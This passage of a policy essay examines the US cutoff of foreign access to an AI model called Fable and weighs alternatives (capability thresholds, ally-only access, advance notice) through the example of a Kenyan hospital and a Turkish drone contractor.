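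His argument is convincing when the person who accepts a risk also gets the benefit, but less so across borders. When an American company sells a powerful model to a customer abroad, the company and the customer benefit, but the harm may fall on a water utility in a third country that never agreed to the risk. Restricting access can also harm people whom nobody consulted.

A government also has special duties to its own people, which can justify serving Americans first when it isn't possible to serve everyone safely at once. Those duties can hardly justify a large loss to foreigners that gains Americans nothing, and in June Americans lost Fable too. The government's motives also matter. The Business Standard columnist notes that most trade restrictions supposedly imposed for security turned out to be mercantilism, meaning they protected a country's own industries, though he thinks it is too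 early to say so of the restrictions on AI.

The utility comparison can also be used to argue against openness, because governments license utilities and sometimes cut them off. Since 1935 American companies have needed federal approval to export electricity. In October 2021 the Federal Communications Commission revoked the permission of China Telecom's American subsidiary to operate, on security grounds. In March 2022 the European Union barred seven Russian banks from SWIFT, the Belgian network banks use to send each other payment instructions. Electricity, telephones and bank payments are still considered utilities, so an American official could fairly say that treating AI as a utility gives foreigners no right to it.

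But governments have usually cut off utilities in a more orderly way. Regulators must approve electricity exports unless they find, after offering a hearing, that the exports would leave Americans short of power or disrupt coordination of the grid. China Telecom's subsidiary had 60 days to close its service. The Russian banks had ten days, during a war, and the EU at first spared two large banks that handled energy payments. US sanctions on Iran are some of the strictest in the world, but the Treasury exempts many ordinary internet communication services and widened that exemption in 2022. So in June 2026 an Iranian could lawfully use an American messaging app, while a Canadian could not lawfully use Fable. The comparison with utilities gives weak support for borderless AI and much stronger support for publishing the criteria for cutoffs, limiting their targets and giving notice.

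Cut-offs also push people toward alternatives. Russia began building its own payment messaging system in 2014, after Western politicians first talked of excluding it from SWIFT, so the 2022 measure hurt Russia less than it would have eight years earlier. After the June order, foreign governments may prepare in the same way.

### Three middle positions and two users

Most people in this debate want something between open access and a closed border. Three proposals can be tested by how they would affect two users. The first user is a public hospital in Kisumu, Kenya, which has two IT staff and uses Fable to summarize referral letters and translate instructions for patients. The second is a company in Turkey that writes guidance software for military drones and uses Fable to check its code.

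Full openness would meet all the hospital's needs, but it would also let the contractor use the models however it liked. The June order cut both off within hours, treating a referral letter and a guidance program alike, although officials had objected to neither.

#### Borderless below a danger threshold

Under this proposal, everyone may use models below some level of danger, and governments restrict only those above it. The nuclear treaty works roughly like this. Kenya has promised never to build a bomb, but a hospital there can still buy radioactive material for medical scans. Anthropic already does something similar by selling Fable worldwide and limiting Mythos to approved organizations. According to 24 Chasa, the company told Politico that its regulatory proposals apply only to the most advanced models.

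The hospital would keep nearly everything it uses, since writing referral letters doesn't require a model that can break into networks. Its two technicians might lose some help, because safeguards against hacking also block some legitimate security work.

A capability threshold gives a foreign military contractor the same access to a model as any other customer, which is a problem if the aim is to deny American technology to foreign militaries. The government's classified benchmark measures how well a model can hack, and a model that scores low can still find errors in guidance software. The threshold therefore needs a separate rule about military use. Export law already contains such rules for some countries, but the provider has to find out who the customer is, and a military engineer's question about steering a drone may look just like a student's. However, a general-purpose model may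 add little to what the engineer could get from a textbook or an open model, so failing to identify him often does little harm.

Such a threshold also has to change as open models improve. According to Solicitors Journal, an open model with abilities like Mythos's could soon run on hardware that a well-funded criminal can afford. Once that happens, keeping Mythos from the hospital's technicians would no longer protect anyone.

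#### Open among allies

Altman's "democratic AI" and Representative Lori Trahan's "Western stack" both belong here. The Economist expects a similar arrangement to emerge, in which America keeps the best capabilities for itself, allies get the next best and everyone else gets a deliberately limited model. It compares this to America keeping the F-22 fighter for itself while selling the F-35 to allies.

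This proposal treats the two users nearly the opposite of how it should. Turkey has been in NATO since 1952, so its contractor would probably qualify. Kenya is not in NATO or the Five Eyes, and none of the 14 countries that the Financial Times named as having members in Anthropic's Mythos program is in Africa. But President Biden designated Kenya a major non-NATO ally in 2024, so the hospital's access would depend on which list officials used. Officials draw up these lists for military reasons, so they are a strange basis for deciding whether a hospital can use AI to summarize referral letters.

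Relations between allies also change faster than alliance membership. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 program in 2019 and sanctioned its defense procurement agency the following year, though Turkey remained in NATO. Limiting access to democracies would raise a similar problem, because US officials would have to decide which countries qualify. An alliance is still a reasonable starting point for a few very powerful models, such as Mythos, where the government has to trust a foreign state to protect what it receives.

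#### Guaranteed notice before any cut-off

Under this proposal, the US government could still cut off foreigners but would have to warn them first. The precedents range from ten days for the Russian banks to three months for Yahoo. Large customers can ask their providers for notice, as Solicitors Journal suggests, but only the government can guarantee it.

Advance notice, if long enough, helps the hospital more than anything except openness itself. A large bank could switch to a tested fallback in a day, but two technicians with no fallback might need a month or more to find another model, try it on old letters and retrain the staff. If no substitute a poor hospital can afford is good enough in Swahili or Luo, notice only delays the loss.

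If the government had given two weeks' notice on June 12, the cut-off would have begun on June 26. Lutnick withdrew the order on June 30, so foreigners would have lost Fable for four days instead of eighteen. Officials would reply that the danger, if it was real, would have lasted two weeks longer.

The contractor could also use the warning to collect as many answers as possible for training its own model. Suppose it runs 100 requests at a time, each producing 100 tokens a second, at $25 per million tokens.

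- Time: 14 days × 86,400 seconds = about 1.2 million seconds.
- Text collected: 1.2 million × 100 × 100 = about 12 billion tokens.
- Cost: 12,000 × $25 = $300,000.

That would be useful training data for a capable laboratory, though a drone company might not know how to use it. A provider could prevent this by limiting each customer to its normal volume during the notice period, which would not harm the hospital.

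Officials would insist on an exception for emergencies, and they would probably have invoked it in June. But the exception could cover only the dangerous use. Fable's safeguards already rerouted blocked requests to an older model, so on June 12 Anthropic could perhaps have sent all programming requests to that model within hours, for users everywhere, and left the rest of Fable running while it built a better filter. This crude measure would have let some programming requests through to Fable and inconvenienced many programmers. The Turkish contractor would have had to check its code with a weaker model, but the hospital in Kisumu would have barely been affected.
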